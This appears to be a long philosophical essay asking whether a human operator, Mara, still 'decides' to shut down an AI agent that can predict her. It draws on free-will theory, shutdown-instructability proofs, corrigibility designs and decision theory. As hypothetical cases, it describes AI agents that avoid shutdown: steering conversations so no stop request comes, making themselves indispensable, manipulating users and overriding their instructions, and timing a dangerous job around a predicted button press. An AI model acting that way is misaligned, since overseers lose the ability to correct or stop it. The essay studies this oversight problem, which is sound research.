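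Carolina Sartorio (2016) tries to do without mechanisms. She argues that the actual causes of an act include the absence of reasons against it. When Mara presses calmly, one cause is that no colleague phoned to say the log was wrong. When she panics, a call might have made no difference, and if so, its absence isn't a cause. Her account captures what went wrong in the panic without dividing Mara's brain into parts. But we must still decide which changes to consider, because a call at 16:55 might have prevented the panic even if one at 16:59 might have come too late.

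### Shutdown without a decision in the model

Computer scientists have defined human control over AI agents in ways that partly resemble these accounts, though for a different purpose. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, consider a sequence in which an agent acts, a human may request shutdown, the agent acts again, and it then either shuts down or doesn't. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window after she does. They write *H* = 0 for a shutdown request, *S* = 0 for a completed shutdown and *U* for how well things go for the human, with zero as a neutral level. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

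- *Obedience:* it is certain to shut down if the human requests it, P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. The intervention matters because the agent must obey even a request that the human wouldn't normally make.
- *Vigilance:* the agent makes sure that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, continuing has a lower expected value than stopping.
- *Caution:* if the agent were shut down, the expected value of *U* would be at least zero. Otherwise the agent could avoid a request by making itself indispensable, for example by becoming the only thing that keeps a hospital's records in order.

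Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions has an expected value of at least zero for the human. Whenever continuing is worse than stopping, she asks the agent to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. She therefore does at least as well as she would with an agent that always shut down, and the caution condition requires that always shutting down have an expected value of at least zero.

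Suppose the log contains 3 errors with probability 0.7 and 50 errors with probability 0.3. Continuing is worth 10 in the first case and −30 in the second, while shutting down is worth 0 in both. Assume also that the agent obeys every request.

- The responsive Mara presses only at 50 errors, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.
- The compulsive Mara always presses, for an expected value of 0.
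- The erratic Mara presses at three errors and not at 50, for an expected value of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−30) = −9.

The compulsive Mara, who requests shutdown every time, is fully vigilant. Carey and Everitt note that a human can always satisfy the condition this way, because vigilance rules out missed requests but not unnecessary ones. Their guarantee covers her even though she doesn't respond to reasons, and she loses only the agent's work. An operator can also respond to reasons without being vigilant. If logs with nine errors are already dangerous and Mara could have worked this out, she misses some dangerous cases by setting her limit at 10 errors. Matilda, who keeps dancing after the news about her mother, would make a poor safety operator.

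None of this requires the human's request to be free, or even to be a decision. Carey and Everitt use decision variables, which have no fixed rule until somebody chooses a policy, only for the agent. They treat *H* as an ordinary variable whose value depends on its causes and some random noise. A fully predictive model of Mara would supply that dependence, so their theorems hold however predictable she is.

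Carey and Everitt also test whether the human is really in control by asking what would happen if she changed her mind. An agent is *non-obstructive* if the human would still do at least as well as under immediate shutdown if her values, and her behavior with them, were to change. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive for every such change that leaves her vigilance intact.

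Carey and Everitt contrast this with an agent that is merely *shutdown aligned*, which stops whenever stopping would be better, whether or not anyone asks. One such agent manipulates the user, works out what she really values from her distorted instruction, and then does the opposite of what she says. It stops at the right times, but it would fail her if she came to care about being obeyed. An agent with an excellent model of Mara could easily become this kind of agent. They prove that an aligned agent has to follow a vigilant human's requests under certain conditions, one of which is that it remains uncertain about her values. An agent that could predict every choice Mara would make might have little uncertainty left. She could then respond perfectly to reasons and still not control whether the agent stops.

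Two of the three conditions are hard to use in practice, because vigilance and caution both refer to what is actually good for the human. A designer who could specify that precisely would have much less need for a shutdown request. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) instead gives the agent five separate goals: deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. Nayebi weights them so that doing the task better can't make up for a failure to defer. Waiting for the human scores +1 on deference, while acting without her or switching itself off scores −1, so the best policy in Nayebi's one-step model is always to wait. If such an agent predicted Mara's press at 16:00, it would leave the pressing to her.

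Nayebi also proves that obedience of this sort is independent of benefit to the human, since a fully correctable agent can do harm on average and one that resists correction can do good. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that shutdown would be harmless and that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt instead require the agent to ensure that the human is vigilant. With the erratic Mara in charge, Nayebi's agent would be just as willing to wait for her, but nothing would guarantee a good result. He contrasts his design with agents that simply try to serve the human's preferences, which Garber and colleagues (2025) found can become *less* willing to wait for the human when she is given more information.

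### Changing what the button does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test for decisions, based on the idea that an agent acts for reasons and so would behave differently if it knew that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the cheese is then moved so that it is usually on the left, the mouse starts choosing left once it has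 had time to learn this.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish the value of each variable in such a model from the rule that sets it. The mouse's choice on one occasion is a value, and its habit of going right is a rule. To count as a decision, a variable must have a rule that changes in response to some change further along the causal chain, such as the cheese being moved, and that stops responding to that change if the variable no longer has any effects. A mouse whose choices made no difference to where it ended up would have no reason to care which side the cheese was on.

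To apply the test to Mara, suppose engineers discover that the errors in the log are harmless and tell her. She raises her limit from 10 to 100. Next, suppose they disconnect the button and tell her that too. The news about the errors now makes no difference to whether she presses. By this test, her press is a decision, and her concern is the harm the agent might do. The test works only if she knows about the changes. If someone secretly rewired the button to double the agent's speed, she would still press it at 14 errors, but that wouldn't show whether her press was a decision.

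Whether the panicked Mara's press passes the test depends on what she would do if she learned that the button was dead. If she would run for the power cable, she is still pursuing an end out of fear, and she decides to shut the agent down even though Frankfurt would say that she doesn't do so freely. If she would keep hitting the button, her press fails. The compulsive Mara's press fails too, so if the agent's designer defined "decides" this way, the agent would not have to stop for her, though Carey and Everitt would require it to obey her.

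Habitual actions are harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. They treat many trained AI systems the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished system doesn't. Suppose Mara set her limit thoughtfully at 09:00 and by 17:00 applies it without thinking, so that nothing anyone told her then would change what she does. Her press would be like the thermostat's click, and we would find a decision only if we counted her thinking that morning as part of the agent.

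Carey and Everitt treat the human as an ordinary variable. This doesn't conflict with the test, because a model with decisions in it becomes an ordinary causal model once someone specifies the rule the decision-maker follows. Kenton and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, one can translate a physical description of a system, which shows how its rules depend on one another, into a description in terms of decisions and goals, and back again. One assumption is that agents always choose what is best by their own standards, which no operator does. Without this assumption, a decision can still pass the test, but things that aren't decisions may pass too.

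The result also depends on which variables the model contains. If it has only the log, the button and the harm, the test identifies the press as the decision. If it also has the brain activity that moves Mara's hand, the hand just follows that activity, and the test places the decision in her brain instead. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on this choice of variables, and add that the level of detail may affect whether the test finds any agents at all. In a model made up only of particles, it would presumably find none, because a particle in Mara's motor cortex cannot be informed that the button has changed and obeys the same laws whatever the button does.

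## The operator described as an agent with beliefs and goals

A model that describes only particles may contain nothing that looks like a decision. Yet by thinking about what Mara knows and wants, a colleague who knows no physics can predict that she will press the button. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued that the success of this method is what makes it true that people have beliefs and desires. If he is right, an agent with a complete physical model of Mara can still find her decision in it, provided that the agent looks for her beliefs and desires.

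### Three ways to predict Mara

Dennett distinguishes three stances that a predictor can take towards a system:

- From the *physical stance*, the predictor uses the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when he foresees what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The agent's model does it for every particle in Mara.
- From the *design stance*, the predictor assumes that the system will do what its design is for. Anyone can look at an alarm clock and tell when it will ring, without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. This stops working if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium.
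- From the *intentional stance*, the predictor treats the system as a rational agent. He works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want. Then he predicts that it will do whatever gets it what it wants if its beliefs are true.

To predict what Mara will do, her colleague takes the intentional stance. Mara will read the log at 17:00, so she will believe that it shows 14 errors. She wants to shut down agents that make more than 10, so she will press the button. Dennett's rule of thumb is to credit people with every relevant truth they have had a chance to learn. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as the hallucination that made three errors look like 14.

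These predictions are seldom exact. In chess, the intentional stance rarely predicts a single move, but it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. Dennett thinks this is enough for having beliefs, which he takes to be nothing more than being a system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great variety. Similarly, Mara decides to press the button if the best description of her in terms of beliefs and goals includes that decision.

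### What the Martians miss

Robert Nozick raised an objection that applies closely to the agent. Suppose Martians arrive who are so good at physics that they understand people as thoroughly as engineers understand thermostats. They see only moving particles on Wall Street, but they can predict days ahead the ink marks on the tape that records the Dow Jones average. They never need to treat anybody as having beliefs. People would then seem to be believers only from the viewpoint of observers with human limitations.

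Dennett answers that these Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and correctly predict every movement of his fingers on the phone and every vibration of his vocal cords. The market would have carried on in much the same way if he had placed the order with different movements, or if another broker had placed it. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern. Dennett compares them to someone who doesn't understand an engine because he doesn't realize that many different devices could serve as its spark plugs.

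He also imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what will happen after they listen to a Mrs. Gardner on the phone. She learns that the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate a huge number of physical interactions, including how the car will slow down five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success without these calculations looks like magic to him.

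Mara could press the button with her thumb or a pen, or ask the colleague beside her to press it. These events have little in common physically. If the agent had learned to recognize her decision as one particular sequence of muscle movements, it would ignore her when she used the pen. It needs to represent the whole class of events that would get the button pressed. A fully predictive model contains the information needed to do this, because it also covers circumstances that never arise. On Dennett's account, "Mara decides" stays true in the agent's new model, but the agent could predict her perfectly for years without grouping the events this way.

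### When a pattern is real

Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern in data is objectively real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit record, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The description can contain mistakes, as long as it is still shorter after we add a list of them.

Suppose Mara has read 1,000 logs. For somebody who already has the logs, recording whether she pressed the button each time takes 1,000 bits. The rule "she presses if there are more than 10 errors" might take 40 bits. If she broke the rule 10 times, listing the exceptions takes about 100 more, since 10 bits are enough to identify any one log. The total is about 140 bits, fewer than the original 1,000, so the pattern is real although the rule sometimes fails. Another colleague might prefer a 100-bit rule that allows for her moods on Fridays and has only four exceptions,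 which also comes to about 140 bits. Dennett accepts that two rival patterns can both be real, and that there may be no further fact about which one gives a person's true beliefs and desires.

The agent's physical model of Mara needs no list of exceptions, but it is much longer than either rule. Each rule takes 140 bits, while a model with even one bit per neuron would take roughly 86 billion, the number of neurons in a human brain.

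This helps with the complaint that the intentional stance is useless to a predictor who doesn't need it. Dennett points out that we could correctly predict that the lectern in his lecture room will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to remain there. He doesn't count the lectern as a believer, because these beliefs and desires give us no predictive power that we didn't already have. By that test, however, a Martian who can predict Mara from physics alone shouldn't count her as one either. Deciding would then exist only for limited observers, and an agent that improved its physical model enough would find that its operator no longer decided anything. Compression gives a better reason to exclude the lectern. Attributing beliefs and desires to Mara shortens the description of her behavior, whoever is predicting her, but "it stays put" is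 already about as short as a description can be, so adding beliefs only lengthens it.

Dennett also replies that the Martians can't avoid the intentional stance altogether. If they make bets with a human, or try to learn what he knows, they have to treat both him and themselves as having beliefs. An agent that takes instructions from people is in a similar position, because it can hardly work out what its designer meant by "decides" if it denies that people mean anything.

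A critic can accept that the pattern is real and still doubt that it consists of decisions. Dennett admits that the intentional stance works at least a little on clams, thermostats and even lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground. Dennett thinks people differ from these things only in degree. A thermostat's internal states could just as well control the water level in a tank, so there is little reason to say they are about heat. As a system gains more ways to learn about its surroundings and act on them, its states could serve fewer other purposes, and its beliefs become more definite. This explains quite well why Mara's thoughts are about the log, but not where deciding begins.

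### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a way to calculate the answer. They describe the same system in two ways. As a *device*, it follows a rule that gives its output for each input. As an *agent*, it has a goal and usually does whatever best achieves that goal. The observer starts by giving the two kinds of description equal odds, watches what the system does, and applies Bayes' rule:

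P(agent | behavior) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed behavior under the agent descriptions taken together, and D is its probability under the device descriptions taken together. Simpler descriptions can have more weight. In one version, a description *n* bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Orseau and colleagues compared agent and device descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The agent descriptions treated the balloons as possible goals, while the device descriptions used rules that chose each move from the previous move and whatever was directly ahead. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the calculation favored the agent description by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles, the calculation favored the device description by hundreds of millions to one. Random movement was also classified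 as a device, with a probability of 92%, though neither kind of description predicted it well.

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned around and went to a different one. It counted as an agent only if the agent descriptions allowed for a change of goal. Otherwise its path looked like a very inefficient way to reach any of the balloons, and the device description fit better. Mara is thinking hardest when she breaks off to phone a colleague before she presses, but an agent whose model of people doesn't allow for changes of mind might classify her as a device at that point.

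Now suppose that both kinds of description predict Mara perfectly. Take four yes-or-no facts: whether the log shows more than 10 errors, whether it comes from a test machine, whether the button is connected, and whether somebody has already stopped the agent. These combine into 16 situations. A device description can list what Mara does in each one, at a cost of 16 bits. An agent description states her goal, which is to stop faulty agents without wasting effort, and let's say this takes 12 bits. Both descriptions give her actual behavior a probability of 1, so only their weights matter:

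P(agent) = 2⁻¹² / (2⁻¹² + 2⁻¹⁶) = 16/17, or about 94%.

This calculation charges nothing for the planning procedure that works out the best action for a given goal. Other ways of weighting the descriptions reverse the result:

| Weighting | Agent description | Device description | Probability that Mara is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning is free | 2⁻¹² | 2⁻¹⁶ | 94% |
| Planning costs 10 bits | 2⁻²² | 2⁻¹⁶ | 1.5% |
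| Planning is free, but each bit of the goal counts double | 2⁻²⁴ | 2⁻¹⁶ | 0.4% |

Orseau and colleagues suggest the double penalty for a version that also penalizes slow computations, because they worry that nearly everything might look like an agent without it.

Watching Mara for longer can't settle the choice between the two descriptions, because both already predict everything she does. Considering more situations favors the agent description, but only up to a point. With 20 yes-or-no facts, the list would need over a million bits, far more than any sensible goal. But a device description could instead be a program that contains both the planning procedure and the goal, which would take 10 + 12 = 22 bits. Even if the planning procedure adds no bits to the agent description, the odds favoring that description over the program can't exceed 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, however complicated Mara's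 behavior is.

Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability, and say the weighting could also depend on the observer's background knowledge and computing power. If "decides" in a shutdown condition requires Mara to be an agent in this sense, "Mara decides" could become false because the AI agent moved to a faster computer, even though Mara hadn't changed. To prevent this, the designer would have to fix the weighting in advance, and the AI agent would have to keep a description of Mara's goals alongside its physical model.

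### One operator, many goals

Simon McGregor, who worked on *Agents and Devices*, has since helped to develop a more skeptical view. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist who knows what a system would do in response to any series of inputs, much as the agent knows this about Mara. The theorist looks for a world the system might believe it is in, and an event it might be trying to bring about there, such that its behavior gives that event the best possible chance. Every deterministic system has at least one such interpretation on which no other behavior would do as well, because the system believes that any departure from what it does would make the event impossible.

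This is as true of a falling rock as of Mara. McGregor and colleagues regard it as a sort of "no-go theorem" for attempts to identify agents by their behavior, and the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether such attempts can succeed even in principle. Orseau and colleagues address the rock case by giving very little weight to a goal that spells out everything the rock does, since such a goal is no shorter than a list of what the rock does. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework does not yet provide a way to judge which interpretations are better, and they doubt that the trivial one would often be useful.

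It's harder to choose between several goals that are all short. Mara may want to stop a faulty agent, silence the alarm that sounds whenever a log is bad, or show her supervisor that she follows the rules. Each goal might predict the same press at 17:00, but only the first clearly makes it a decision to shut the agent down. The agent can rule out some goals by experimenting on its model, such as by removing the alarm and checking whether Mara still presses. But many interpretations can fit everything a system would ever do, so better prediction won't necessarily leave just one.

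McGregor and colleagues also note that their framework doesn't distinguish the belief that a jar contains seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although someone can hold the first without the second. The framework would also be hard to apply to an operator who decided to press the red button and had forgotten what the button did.

It is also a problem if the agent's model gives Mara an exact probability of pressing, such as 97%. No goal can make that mixture of pressing and not pressing the only best policy for an ideally rational agent, because if the mixture is best, always pressing and never pressing must be just as good. McGregor and colleagues show that limits on memory can change this. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem by letting their agents make occasional mistakes.

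A description of Mara as an agent can also draw on her internal states. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from a system's physical states and ask whether some map consistently assigns beliefs to them. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't observe everything that matters.) Whenever the system receives information, its new state must map to the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from the previous belief. The system must also always take the action that is best given its beliefs and goal.

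Say Mara's brain state at 16:59 maps to a 20% belief that the agent is faulty. She thinks a faulty agent has a 90% chance of making more than 10 errors, and a sound one has a 10% chance. Once she has seen 14 errors, her brain state must map to a belief of

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%.

If it still maps to 20%, the interpretation fails. Her beliefs only have to be consistent, not correct, so a hallucination wouldn't disqualify her. Requiring exact Bayesian reasoning probably would disqualify her, along with any real operator. A designer could relax that requirement, and the agent could then store an approximate map from Mara's brain states to beliefs and goals. "Mara decides" would stay true in that model. The designer would still have to say which goals count as wanting to shut the agent down.

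### Two futures at the level of agents

Christian List wants to preserve more than a useful description. He agrees with incompatibilists that a free agent must be able to do otherwise, and he doesn't think it is enough that she *would* have done otherwise if she had tried. In *Agential possibilities* (2023), he also sympathizes with Helen Steward's view that acting means settling something that was open until then. If Steward is right, a being with no open alternatives isn't an agent at all, so the question is whether Mara decides anything, as well as whether she is free.

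List (2014), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, looks for open alternatives at the level of psychology. When 11 errors and a waiting hospital leave Mara torn, any of four arrangements of the particles in her and her office, *a1* to *a4*, would count as the same state of mind and surroundings.

```
Physical level
   16:59            17:00
    a1  --------->   b1   (presses)
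    a2  --------->   b2   (presses)
    a3  --------->   b3   (presses)
    a4  --------->   b4   (leaves the button)

Level of agents
   16:59            17:00
                +->  presses
   Mara torn  --|
                +->  leaves the button
```

Each physical state leads to only one future, so determinism is true at the physical level. But the psychological state "Mara torn" can lead to two, because it covers physical states with different futures. List counts an action as possible for an agent if the agent does it in some history that matches the actual one so far at the psychological level. In this sense Mara can press the button or leave it, even if her physical state is *a1*.

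List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, holds, like Rummens and Cuypers, that a free choice can be predictable. He sets three conditions for free will: acting on beliefs and goals, having alternatives, and having causal control. For causal control, the person's mental state must make the difference to what she does. Mara's intention to press made the difference, because without it she wouldn't have pressed. If her neurons had been in a slightly different state, she might still have pressed, so their exact state didn't make the difference.

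### If the agent knows the microstate

But the agent knows that Mara is in *a1*, so it can cross out the other three lines in the diagram, leaving only the press. The openness appears to have come from not knowing which line she was on.

List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, calls this the most common objection to his view. He replies that it just repeats that physics is deterministic, which he had already granted. By definition, what is possible at the level of agents doesn't depend on microstates, so learning the microstate can't show that an action was impossible at that level. He adds that there may be no bottom level of description to settle the question. He and Marcus Pivato showed that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent.

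The objector can still ask why a future that starts from *a4* should count as open to Mara when she is in *a1*. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* raises this kind of worry with an "atomic slit case", which is meant to show that physical information bears on what an agent can do. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model from assumptions List accepts and concludes that physical determinism does make it impossible for the agent to do otherwise.

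List's best defense relies on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's argument that "can" always means "can, in view of" something. A traveler can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of her bank balance. A judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise doesn't mean in view of the entire physical history of the world. Similarly, Mara can leave the button alone in view of her capacities as an agent, but not in view of *a1*. The agent's forecast establishes the second claim without making the first one false. Incompatibilists will say that only the second matters to freedom, and Kratzer's point about language doesn't show that they are wrong.

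List also argues that we should treat choices as real because we need them to explain what people do. Nobody denies that unemployment exists just because quantum mechanics doesn't mention it. But he admits that he would have to give up this argument if science no longer needed to describe people as making choices. The agent may already have no need to describe them that way. List denies free will to thermostats and simple chess computers because we can explain them without mentioning choice, and the agent could say the same about Mara.

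In a draft from late 2024, List asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to see a system as making choices, but in the March 2025 version he requires only "good explanatory reasons". Mara might fail the first test once the agent can predict her without psychology, but she would probably pass the second, because explaining isn't the same as predicting. List describes two taxi drivers who take him to two different stations. Somebody could trace every particle in both cabs without noticing what the trips had in common, which is that each driver understood where List wanted to go and had a reason to take him there. An agent would need the same kind of explanation to understand what all Mara's presses had in common.

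When the log shows 14 errors and no hospital is waiting, perhaps every physical state that fits Mara's state of mind leads to a press. List accepts that determinism *at the level of psychology* would remove the ability to do otherwise, and the agent's model could be used to check whether it holds in her case. He might compare her to Martin Luther, who said he could do no other. List takes Luther to mean only that he couldn't do otherwise without betraying his values. In List's formal model, though, an alternative needs at least one line that leads to it. If no line leads to Mara not pressing, she has no alternative in the case where shutdown is most clearly right, and on Steward's view she doesn't even act.

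A coarser description of Mara, such as one that leaves out how firmly she has made up her mind, might restore the alternative. List would let our best theory of human behavior determine how coarse the description should be. On his account, to see that Mara decides, the agent needs such a theory alongside its physics, and a map showing which physical states count as the same state of mind. "Mara decides" then stays true in the agent's model only if the theory's categories are broad enough to leave her an alternative.

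## The decision as the output of an algorithm

List locates Mara's alternatives in a coarser description of her than the one physics gives. Some researchers in AI and decision theory look for them in the process of deciding. They regard Mara as a physical process that computes a choice, and her options as what this process compares before it reaches a result. A complete physical model is compatible with this description, because the particles in her brain carry out the computation.

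### Choosing from inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she wants to change. Alexei can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pictures, so he imagines different presses and picks the best. He is outside the game and never has to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same stuff, and her action is another fact about that world. Since she only ever takes one action, it isn't obvious what it means for her to choose one that is better than the rest. Embedded agency is the study of agents in Emmy's position, which is also Mara's.

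Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, explains what such an agent might mean by "could". He describes a simple planning program that starts with a list of actions and labels every state it can find a way to reach. A driver who knows the way from San Jose to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, can label Berkeley "reachable" without leaving home. The program has to treat every action on its list as available, or it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky thinks the feeling that we could do several things is what this labeling feels like from the inside. He says he could step off a cliff if he wanted to, although his brain may make it physically impossible for him to want to.

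As a definition of ability, this would fail for the same reason as the early compatibilist one, because it would count Danielle as able to pick up the blond dog just because she could if she wanted to. It better describes what deliberation requires. Mara works out that if she presses the button, she loses an evening's work, and if she doesn't, a faulty agent runs all night. She prefers to lose the work, so she presses it. Only one of these futures happens, but she can't know which until she has compared them. Her brain couldn't skip the comparison and go straight to the only possible result, because the comparison is what makes it the only possible result.

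Mara is part of the physics, so physics determines the decision through Mara's deliberation. In *Thou Art Physics*, Yudkowsky describes the mistaken picture as a diagram in which "Me" and "Physics" compete to determine the future, so that if physics determines all of it, nothing is left for me to do. *Timeless Control* gives two statements that are both true in a deterministic world: the state of the universe at 6:30 fixed everything that followed, and the water wouldn't have spilled at 7:00 if Yudkowsky hadn't dropped the glass.

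Readers of Yudkowsky's essay on "could" disagreed about whether this leaves any real choice. He told them that choosing "does not require that it be physically possible to have chosen differently", and one replied that this was a matter of definition, not fact. Another reader, Joseph Knecht, wanted to abandon the concept of choice as scientists had abandoned caloric, and a third answered that choice is more like heat. The comparison with heat seems right for the word "decides", because people used the word for this process before anyone could describe it physically. But that doesn't settle whether the process is free. Stephen Wolfram has suggested that human will appears free because nobody can find a shortcut to the result of the brain's computation. Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will can appear free without being free, and the same objection applies to Yudkowsky's account if we take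 it as a defense of free will.

In the same discussion, Scott Aaronson raised the more practical problem that our brains may never list many of the things we could do. Mara may not consider leaving the button alone when the log shows 14 errors, because her rule already covers the case. An agent that searched her brain for a comparison of options made at 17:00 might find none, and would then have to look back to 09:00, when she chose the rule.

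### Five dollars or ten

To compare options, Mara has to suppose she takes each one in turn. This is hard to program into a machine that knows itself well. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with the *five-and-ten problem*, in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money.

If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, it can't use ordinary conditional probability to work out what would happen if it did. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action, and here both of those are zero, so the result is undefined.

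An agent that uses logic can take the smaller of two bills. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that chooses between a 5 and a 10. It has access to its own code and the code of its world, which pays it the value of the bill it takes. The program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If the search is long enough, however, the program always takes the 5.

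The explanation depends on two facts about logic. In classical logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is true whenever *p* is false. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. A long enough search then finds a proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, the program takes the 5.
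3. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the 10, so "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true as well, because its first part is false.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. The program can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that too.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
7. The program finds the proof and takes the 5.

Every step of the proof is valid. The statement "if the program takes the 10, it gets nothing" is true in formal logic, but only because the program never takes the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*.

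They also explain why some obvious repairs don't work. One is to make the program slightly unsure of what it will do, perhaps because a cosmic ray might strike its circuits. But the program may then expect to take the unusual action only if it has been damaged, and avoid that action because it expects the damage to come with it. Another is to make the program act at random now and then, so that it learns what each action leads to. But an action can have different results as a one-off than as a habit. A security guard who steals once on a random impulse may get away with it, but an interviewer who can read character won't hire a habitual thief. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same failure in agents with probabilistic beliefs about their own actions.

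People manage to take the $10. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 may think she'd have to be blind to take the $5, but she still knows that $5 is less. Similarly, Mara might say she'd have to be asleep to ignore 14 errors, and still know what would happen if she ignored them. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something here that they don't yet understand.

### Supposing that a function gives another answer

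Let M(*n*) be what Mara does when the log shows *n* errors, and assume for simplicity that her brain is deterministic. M(14) is "press". If we ask what she would have done with 3 errors, we are asking for M(3), the value of the same function for a different input. But if we suppose that she leaves the button alone at 14 errors, and keep the function and everything else she sees the same, we are supposing that M(14) is "leave". That is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 equaling anything but 7,336. A *logical counterfactual* is the supposition that a fixed computation gives an output it does not give.

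*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) builds a theory of rational choice on such suppositions. Under this theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output of that function would have the best results. The theory differs from more familiar ones when somebody has predicted the choice, as in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has filled the opaque box only if she predicted that the chooser would leave the $1,000 behind.

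*Causal* decision theory considers only what the physical act brings about. Since the opaque box is already full or empty, taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. *Functional* decision theory supposes a different output wherever something computes the function, including in the predictor's model of the chooser. The expected winnings are then:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

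In terms of interventions, a causal decision theorist sets do(act = one box), and a functional decision theorist sets do(output of my decision function = one box).

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chooser and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe computing the same sum. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they must give the same answer. The link depends on this shared computation, and a correlation alone isn't enough. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The lesion doesn't compute anybody's decision, so functional decision theory, like causal decision theory, gives no reason not to smoke.

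Mara could face a problem like Newcomb's. Suppose the agent can run a dangerous job at 16:00 that will be over by 17:00, and it runs the job only if it predicts that she won't press the button. She loses 10 if the job runs. Pressing the button loses her 1 in work and can't undo the job. If she reasons causally, she thinks the job has already either run or not, so pressing would only lose her 1 more. She doesn't press, the agent has predicted this and run the job, and she loses 10. If she treats her decision as the output of a function that the agent has also computed, she presses and loses only 1. A causal decision theorist would reply that by 17:00 she gains nothing by pressing, but would agree that it would have been worth committing herself that morning to pressing.

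This may not give Mara control over the agent's earlier act, since one could object that nobody controls a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this objection. They reply that a deterministic agent who follows causal decision theory also has only one act she can really take, and she too chooses by imagining others, so any objection in principle to controlling the function would also apply to controlling the act. The reply puts the two theories on an equal footing but doesn't show that either kind of agent has control. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their theory doesn't depend on any doctrine of free will.

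Functional decision theory is also incomplete, because it needs a graph of what else would change if a function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call discovering such graphs from evidence perhaps the largest open problem in their field. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) restates the theory in more standard causal terms and likewise concludes that it would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.

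### Two ways to do without logical counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor, who has written on the foundations of agency, doubts that anyone can fill this gap. She imagines a robot that learns its own source code, A, and then takes action X, believing that it could have taken Y. Later it runs A on the same observations and necessarily gets X. A world in which A gives Y on those observations is incoherent, so reasoning about it eventually leads to a contradiction. She considers two ways to avoid the contradiction.

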